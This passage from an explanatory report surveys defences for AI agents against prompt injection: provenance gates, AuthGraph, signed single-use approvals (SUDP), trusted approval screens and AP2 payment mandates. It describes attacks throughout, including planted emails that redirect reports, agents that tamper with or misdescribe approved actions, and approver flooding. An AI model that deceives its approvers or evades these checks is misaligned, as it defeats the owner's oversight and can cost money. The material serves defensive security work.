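$$\Pi_\alpha = \{S\} \cup \{O\} \cup \{S,O\} = \{S,O\}$$

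This set contains $S$, which the owner doesn't trust, so the gate blocks the job unless the owner approves it. If the owner had described the check in a new conversation with no stored text from strangers, the set would have been $\{O\}$ and the scheduler could have accepted the job at once.

The gate also fails closed, unlike OpenClaw's owner downgrade. It blocks an action if it can't identify everything in the causal context, if any item has no label, or if the action changes something and isn't on the list of known types.

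### What an approval covers

An approval has to apply to this particular job. If the owner approved scheduling in general, the agent could use that approval for a different address. The gate therefore computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact action:

$$\delta(\alpha) = H(kind,\ sort(causal),\ cjson(args),\ target,\ ownerDevice)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns its input into a fixed-length string, called a digest, that changes if any part of the input changes. The input covers the type of action, a sorted list of the items that contributed to it, its settings written in a standard form, its target, and the sender and device it will run under. The software fills in any default settings before hashing, so the digest matches what it will execute.

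The owner's approval contains this digest, an expiry time, the approver's identity and a number that works only once. If the agent changes the destination after the owner approves the job, the new digest won't match. If it submits the same job twice, the second attempt fails because the gate has already used up the number. (The next section covers how an owner sees and signs an approval like this.)

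The list of contributing items makes the approval very narrow. On a literal reading of the formula, a new message entering the conversation before the job reaches the scheduler changes the digest, and the owner has to approve the job again.

Creating the job and sending each daily report over the network are separate consequential actions. If the gate checked every delivery, the stranger's label would require a new approval each morning. That would be safe but would largely defeat the purpose of scheduling the report. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how a standing approval for a recurring delivery would work.

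### What the proof assumes and the code leaves out

Maloyan and Namiot's theorem states that every action the gate allows either has only trusted labels or has a fresh approval from a trusted person for that exact action. It depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every read or write of data that can reach the model goes through a checkpoint | An action could bypass the gate |
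| The software takes source labels from an authenticated sender, and the model can't edit them | A stranger's text could receive the owner's label |
| The software can list everything that contributed to an action, or else blocks it | The gate could miss a stranger's contribution |
| Approvals arrive through a separate channel that the model can't write to | The agent could approve its own action |
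| Nobody can forge the signature on an approval | An attacker could invent one |
| Each approval works once, and the record of used approvals is permanent | An attacker could reuse an old approval |
| Different actions have different digests, and the same action always has the same one | Approval for one action could cover another |

The first assumption is especially demanding because a skill that writes to the disk or contacts a server directly could avoid the checkpoints. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the whole agent. They tested whether the OpenClaw code paths their argument relies on exist, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove every access goes through a checkpoint. They leave the last four assumptions to whoever deploys the system.

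The theorem also doesn't cover whether a trusted sender is right. If an engineer forwards the stranger's tip from a trusted account, the gate would presumably label it with the engineer's name. The job could then go ahead without approval, even though the stranger chose the address.

The full design has ten checkpoints, which the paper calls hooks. Five of them record labels, and the other five can block actions. The published code includes five hooks, which cover incoming messages, memory writes, memory retrieval, the model's tool requests and changes to the schedule. These are enough to demonstrate the health-check scenario. In the tests, the gate blocked the job with the stranger's address and allowed one that came entirely from the owner.

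However, the tests used stand-ins for two of OpenClaw's scheduling functions, and Maloyan and Namiot had not added the gate to OpenClaw itself. The gate still lacks hooks for shell commands, file changes, outgoing messages and network traffic, and the creation and loading of skills. A release at the web shop would probably use a shell command or a network request, so the published code would not yet protect it.

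Maloyan and Namiot also have not measured how well the gate stops attacks. They plan a study with at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence, with 50 harmless turns between planting the text and the test. They will also use 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much useful work the gate prevents. For now, the only support for the gate is its logic and a small demonstration.

### How often the owner would have to approve

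The gate labels an action according to everything in the conversation, even material that had no effect on it. Suppose OpenClaw's heartbeat reads one customer email in the morning. If the owner then asks the agent to send a message to the accountant, the customer's label applies to that message and to every later request until the session resets.

An owner who asks for 15 consequential actions after that first email would have to approve all 15. Starting a new session may not help much, because OpenClaw loads its memory files when a session begins, and a single note based on a stranger's email would bring the label back. Each approval clears one action but leaves the note's label in place, so the owner could have to keep approving actions for months because of the same note.

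The labels are this broad because nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input influenced its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open problem and warns of "label explosion", where every item ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

The closest measurement comes from Kolluri and colleagues, whose basic agent with labels followed a similar rule. With GPT-5, the labels alone reduced approvals by only 22 per cent. The reduction could well be smaller for a personal agent with months of stored notes.

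Splitting work between agents can limit how far labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that passed labelled information to each other and never removed a label. Giving the sensitive tool calls to a few agents kept more of the other agents' work free of labels. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement they tested stopped the spread entirely.

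The simulation used no language model and counted labelled tool calls rather than failed tasks, but its advice still suits the web shop. One agent could read the mailbox while another, with separate memory, handles the owner's requests. The owner would then need to approve an action only when it used something from the mail agent. If the owner asked for the health check from the email, the second agent would have to retrieve the note and its label, so the owner would be asked to approve the action when approval was useful.

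### When the owner points to the email

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues instead that an owner who tells an agent to act on a particular email has chosen to trust its contents for that task. On this view, any resulting harm comes from the owner's decision, and the agent hasn't exceeded its authority.

This position comes from work on AuthGraph, a defence that compares two graphs of a task. A planning model builds the first from the owner's request and the list of available tools, without seeing any outside text. The second records what the agent actually did. AuthGraph checks that the two match on the tools used and the source of each important setting. If the owner asks for a flight and a hotel, for example, the flight number has to come from the flight search. A number planted in a hotel listing would fail the check, even though booking a flight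 was part of the plan.

This is more precise than labelling an action with everything in the conversation. If the owner typed the address for the health-check results, AuthGraph could match it to the request, and an unrelated customer email in the same session would make no difference. But the results are less certain, because AuthGraph uses a model for some comparisons that simple text matching can't settle.

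With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 40 to 1 per cent, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79 to 76 per cent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 39 to 2 per cent, and task completion without an attack fell from 53 to 51 per cent.

But the comparison can't detect every change of destination. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her details are in a file. An attacker plants an instruction in the file to invite a different address instead. The normal run and the attacked run use the same tools in the same order, and both take the address from the file the user named, so AuthGraph has no basis for blocking one and allowing the other.

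About 40 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks ask the agent to rely on outside content in this way. Wang and colleagues found that an attack of this kind succeeded in two of 60 samples, and they disclose that they left both out of their results. The excluded cases are few, but they make up 3.3 per cent of those samples, which is more than the reported attack rate of 2 per cent.

Their argument has some merit. People use agents to pay invoices and accept invitations, and an agent that never acts on information in an email can't do either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also points out that agents may need to follow outside documents. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the stricter CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

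But an owner can trust an email for one purpose without trusting everything in it. In the health-check scenario, the owner wanted a daily check and probably never considered where the results would go. The owner may not have read the email, or may have forgotten who sent it. A destination the owner never saw is hard to call the owner's own decision.

AuthGraph would probably allow the stranger's address, because it came from the note the owner asked the agent to use. Maloyan and Namiot's gate would block it until the owner approved. Requiring approval seems better for a new destination, since the owner has just made a request and is there to respond. Answering one question that shows the address and the sender would take little effort, and the owner might spot the problem immediately.

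Asking the same question about every harmless detail in an email would be excessive. Kolluri and colleagues' option of endorsing the whole email once is a compromise for longer tasks. It suits an email the owner has read carefully, but endorsing the health-check tip would also approve its address.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests trusting some material if its source can be authenticated, such as signed documentation or code changes from a known maintainer. For the web shop, the simplest version would be a short list of approved destinations for scheduled reports. The scheduler could accept those without asking and require the owner's approval for any other address, whatever the conversation contained.

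Wang and colleagues' position is much harder to defend for a scheduled run. If the owner saves a prompt telling the nightly agent to follow instructions in support emails, their reasoning implies that the owner has chosen to trust every future message from anyone who knows the address. Anthropic's rule that a saved prompt can't approve an action is safer here. The agent can prepare any requested action, but it should wait to take a privileged one until the owner has seen what the action will do and where the details came from.

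## Approvals that authorise one exact action

Asking the owner to approve an action before it happens works only if the agent can't misdescribe the action, change it after approval or reuse the approval. An ordinary "approve" button in the agent's chat window often allows all three. The agent writes the text above the button, and the click may apply to a tool or a whole session instead of one payment.

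In a stronger design, the agent only proposes the action. A person reads it on a display the agent doesn't control and signs it. A separate program, the custodian, then carries out what the person signed. The custodian holds the credential, so a nightly run can prepare a refund but cannot issue it.

### A refund under the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Developers usually let an agent act by giving it a key, which the agent can use for anything the key permits. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure". Its Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) instead delegates one use of a key and never gives the agent the key itself.

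The owner's approval is a signature made with WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. A phone or security key creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key and gives a website the public key. When the owner logs in, the website sends a random value called a challenge. The device checks the owner's fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs the challenge with the private key, and the website verifies the signature with the public key. In SUDP, the challenge is a digest that depends on the proposed action, so the signature approves that action.

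Suppose the web shop's nightly agent reads an email from an American customer whose mug arrived broken, and proposes a refund of 40 dollars on order 4821. The owner has already registered a passkey with the custodian and stored the payment provider's key there. The refund then goes through these steps:

1. The agent makes an ordinary refund request, but puts a reference where the key would go. The reference names the key without giving any power to use it.
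2. Software at the boundary rewrites the request as a canonical description, in a fixed format that always represents the same action with the same bytes.
3. The custodian issues a random token that works once and expires within minutes.
4. The owner's phone displays the description. If the owner approves, the phone signs a digest of the description and the token.
5. The phone sends the custodian the description, the token, the signature and a value that unlocks the custodian's encrypted store. Encryption hides all of this from the agent, even if the agent relays the message.
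6. The custodian marks the token as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes the digest and verifies the signature.
7. If everything matches, the custodian decrypts the payment key, sends the refund and returns only the result to the agent.

For this refund, the description could contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Use a stored key |
| Target | The payment provider's key |
| Scope | Refund 40.00 US dollars on order 4821 to the card used for the purchase |
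| Who may redeem the approval | The shop's custodian |
| Expiry | 10:00 today |
| Number of uses | 1 |

If $o$ is this description and $r$ is the token, the phone signs

$$\beta = H(DS \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o))$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ joins two values, and $DS$ is a fixed label that keeps a signature made for another purpose from counting here.

The unlocking value comes from the owner's passkey, and the custodian doesn't keep it in permanent storage. Someone who stole a copy of the custodian's disk would therefore have the encrypted payment key but couldn't decrypt it.

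### Changing the refund after approval

Suppose an instruction planted in another email now leads the agent to tamper with the approved refund.

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Raise the amount to 400 dollars | The digest no longer matches the signature, so the custodian refuses |
| Send the money to a different card | The custodian refuses for the same reason |
| Change the number of uses from 1 to 10 | The custodian refuses, because the signature covers that field too |
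| Submit the same approval twice | The custodian refuses the second attempt because it has already used the token |
| Propose a second refund of 40 dollars | The owner receives a new request |

The custodian uses up the token even when a later check fails, so tampering can force the owner to approve again but can't move any money.

These refusals depend on a complete description. If the shop's developers left the destination card out of the description, the agent could change the card without changing the digest. Yu and colleagues therefore assume in their security proof that the description includes every detail that affects what the action is allowed to do, that the owner's device displays all of those details faithfully, and that the custodian accepts no further details from the agent after approval.

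The custodian also has to run where the agent can't alter it. An attacker who breaks into the custodian while it processes a refund can read every secret in the store, because the custodian decrypts the whole store to get one key. Yu and colleagues suggest running it in specially protected hardware to reduce this risk.

SUDP itself adds almost no delay. In a test on one machine, a complete request took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a key. That test used a simulated passkey and left out the time a person takes to decide. Yu and colleagues have not measured how many approvals a realistic workload would need, and their proofs have not yet been machine-checked.

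An owner can also sign a standing grant, which works repeatedly until it expires. This suits low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. The custodian would presumably need to keep the unlocking value in memory for as long as the grant lasts, which gives an intruder more time to steal the secrets. A broad standing grant for refunds would also let a compromised nightly run issue refunds without further approval.

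### When the description on screen is wrong

A signature over the right digest doesn't help if the owner has read a false description of the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) distinguishes two protections. Effect binding means the approval covers every detail of the action and the software executes exactly the approved version. Trusted rendering means software outside the agent's control builds the approval screen from those same details.

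In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address, then describes the action as sending the report to the boss. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted this true but incomplete description. All 15 refused when they saw a screen that was generated from the actual email request and listed both recipients.

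The study describes twelve kinds of attack on approvals, several of which also affect what the screen shows. An agent can push a harmful command out of view with thousands of blank characters, or name a field so that it looks like a trusted label. In one test of the Model Context Protocol's form prompts, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests. The protocol's specification directs sensitive interactions to a different mode, but a developer could still use the forms for payments.

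Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to test both protections. Its approval screen lists every recipient in the title, replaces hidden characters with visible markers, and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled untrusted. The owner signs with a passkey on a phone, and ASU executes only its stored copy of the action. If the agent sends different details after the approval, ASU rejects the request and runs nothing.

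Existing agent software is often much weaker. In an audit of ten agent runtimes, the researchers could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let another party or program change the action after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, resumed a saved run and executed the action it contained, even if that action differed from what the person had approved. A team choosing a runtime for the web shop could test this safely by approving a dummy refund, changing the amount and resuming the run.

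### What binding and trusted rendering prevented

The main experiments compared ASU with weaker forms of approval. Some used simulated people with assumed habits, others used language models, and none involved human approvers.

| Attack and approver | Weaker approval | Attacks succeeding with weaker approval | Attacks succeeding with ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the action after approval; simulated person who sometimes misses details | Covers the session | 100% | 0% |
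| Reuse an old approval; same simulated person | Covers the session | 100% | 0% |
| Describe an injected action falsely; simulated person who compares every detail | Agent writes the screen | 54% | 3% |
| Describe an injected action falsely; simulated person who believes the agent | Agent writes the screen | 54% | 54% |
| Various misleading requests; 15 language models | Agent writes the screen | 70% | 2% |

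The results in the first two rows follow almost directly from the design, since an approval that names no action can't distinguish one action from another. The rows on false descriptions show that trusted rendering helps only if the approver reads the trusted part. For the simulated person who believed the agent, removing the agent's explanation from ASU's screen reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 54 to 5 per cent.

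The language models also refused more harmless requests when they saw more detail. They refused none when they saw only the agent's description, but 16 per cent when they saw ASU's screen. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2 per cent.

In the experiments, approving on a phone did no better than approving on a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. But no experiment included an attacker who controlled that computer's display, which is the main case where a separate phone should help. The phone also produces a signature that someone else can verify later.

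A passkey signs the digest without displaying it, so the owner still depends on the web page that shows the action. An attacker who controlled that page could display the 40-dollar refund while asking the phone to sign the digest of a different one. Tamarin, the program Kodathala and colleagues used to check their proofs, found this attack when they removed the assumption that the page shows the action being signed.

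### Limits signed in advance with AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a person sign limits on a purchase beforehand, so an overnight run can buy something without waiting for a new signature. The first version, 0.1, focused on purchases with the buyer present. The current version, 0.2, added purchases with nobody present, as The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reported. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is continuing the standardisation work.

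Suppose the web shop is running low on boxes, and on Friday the owner permits the agent to buy a particular size from either of two suppliers for at most 300 dollars before Monday. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the owner reviews these limits on a Trusted Surface, which must use ordinary code rather than a language model, and signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay.

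Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so someone who copied them would also need the agent's private key to use them. When the nightly run finds suitable boxes, the merchant sends the agent a signed version of the order. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact order and presents them with the owner's open ones.

The merchant checks the order against the owner's limits. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment, and so does the card network if one is involved. They must all run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use AI elsewhere. A saved prompt doesn't count as consent in Claude Code, but other companies can check a purchase against a signed mandate.

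A compromised run can still misuse whatever the owner left open. It could choose the more expensive supplier, spend the full 300 dollars when 100 would have been enough, or buy boxes the shop no longer needs. If the owner had written "packaging" instead of a box size, the run could buy packaging the shop can't use. If the owner had approved a marketplace, the attacker might be able to sell through it and receive the money.

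The agent might also exceed the budget by making several purchases. AP2 forbids it from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule applies to the shopping agent, which a planted instruction may control. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample software rejected attempts to change the payee or currency, but accepted two payments that were each below the budget when nobody supplied a running total. Two orders of 290 dollars could then both pass under the owner's 300-dollar limit.

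The shop should therefore confirm that its credential provider keeps a running total of spending across purchases. A prepaid card holding 300 dollars would also cap the loss, whatever happened to the mandate.

Narrow limits help too. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can also require the buyer to return and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Even a precise limit can become wrong if circumstances change. The web shop's owner might buy boxes elsewhere on Saturday and forget that the agent still has permission to order more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that permission given in advance may not suit the later situation.

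### How carefully people check requests

Signed refunds and signed spending limits both depend on the owner reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, so this doesn't show that learning about incidents made developers careless. But it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to fix the problem. The survey relied on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample.

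In another survey, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6 per cent said they took extra care with requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. A refund request might therefore get more attention than a request to read a file, though an owner who approves dozens of refunds every morning may stop seeing them as unusual.

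The same paper cites a 93 per cent approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. Anthropic's test, described earlier, is stronger evidence, because the paid participants refused few of the clearly dangerous commands.

Poor prompts contribute too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the action's effect well enough (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Binding the approval to the command's text doesn't help if the agent can edit the script afterwards, so the signed description must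 also include a digest of the script.

An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending many requests. ASU limits how many can wait at once and blocks an agent after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with a simulated person. Its option to "allow similar" actions also made a careless approver more vulnerable, because one careless approval covered later uses. Attempts to redirect a later message to a new recipient succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the option, compared with 30 per cent without it.

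Asking for approval less often may help if the remaining requests are the important ones. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when people had to approve everything and 31 per cent when they had to approve only amounts and new payees. With no approval requests, the rate was 62 per cent. The difference between 35 and 31 per cent depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, so it's weak evidence for either policy.

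SUDP lets an owner approve a list of actions with one signature. This would be convenient for the shop's refunds, and the custodian would still refuse any change to the list. But an owner who signs for 60 refunds at once could easily miss one that shouldn't be there. The fixed limits described earlier would allow small refunds without a signature, leaving the owner only the unusual ones to check.

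### An accurate request for the wrong refund

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SUDP will carry out a harmful request if its description is accurate and the owner approves it. For example, if the customer lied about the broken mug, the shop will lose money when the owner signs, even if the approval screen correctly shows 40 dollars, order 4821 and the original card.

The screen shows what the payment will do but not whether the customer deserves it, so the owner still needs the email and the order record to judge that. SUDP's signature does not identify the email as the source of the request, but a provenance gate could.

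### Waiting until morning

The nightly agent proposes the refund at 2 a.m., while the owner is asleep. SUDP's token expires within minutes, so the shop can't leave the signing request on the owner's phone until morning. The shop would have to save the proposal and ask the custodian for a new token when the owner is ready.

The situation may also have changed by then. If a colleague has already refunded the order by hand, the custodian could pay the customer twice, because the approved description is still valid. The payment program should therefore check the order again immediately before paying. A refund can usually wait a few hours, but a nightly job that must restart a failed service may not be able to wait that long.

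### Services that accept only broad tokens

Many services can't verify a signature that authorises a single refund. They accept an ordinary token, which may allow its holder to issue refunds, read customer records and change account settings. SUDP can work with such a service because the custodian presents the token itself. The service can't tell an approved refund from any other use of the token, so only the custodian restricts the token to the approved refund.

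This protects the shop only if no usable copy of the payment token exists outside the custodian. If an engineer copies the token to the custodian but leaves the old copy on the nightly machine, the agent can use it to contact the payment provider directly, without approval. The engineer should issue a new token to the custodian, revoke the old one and test that it no longer works, as Cline learned to do.

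The result of an approved action can also contain a new credential. Suppose the owner approves a request to connect a reporting tool, and the payment provider replies with a reusable access token. SUDP keeps the original token from the agent, but Yu and colleagues let each deployment decide what the custodian may return. If the custodian passes the whole reply to the nightly run, the agent receives a token it can use without further approval. The custodian should store the new token and tell the agent only that the connection succeeded.
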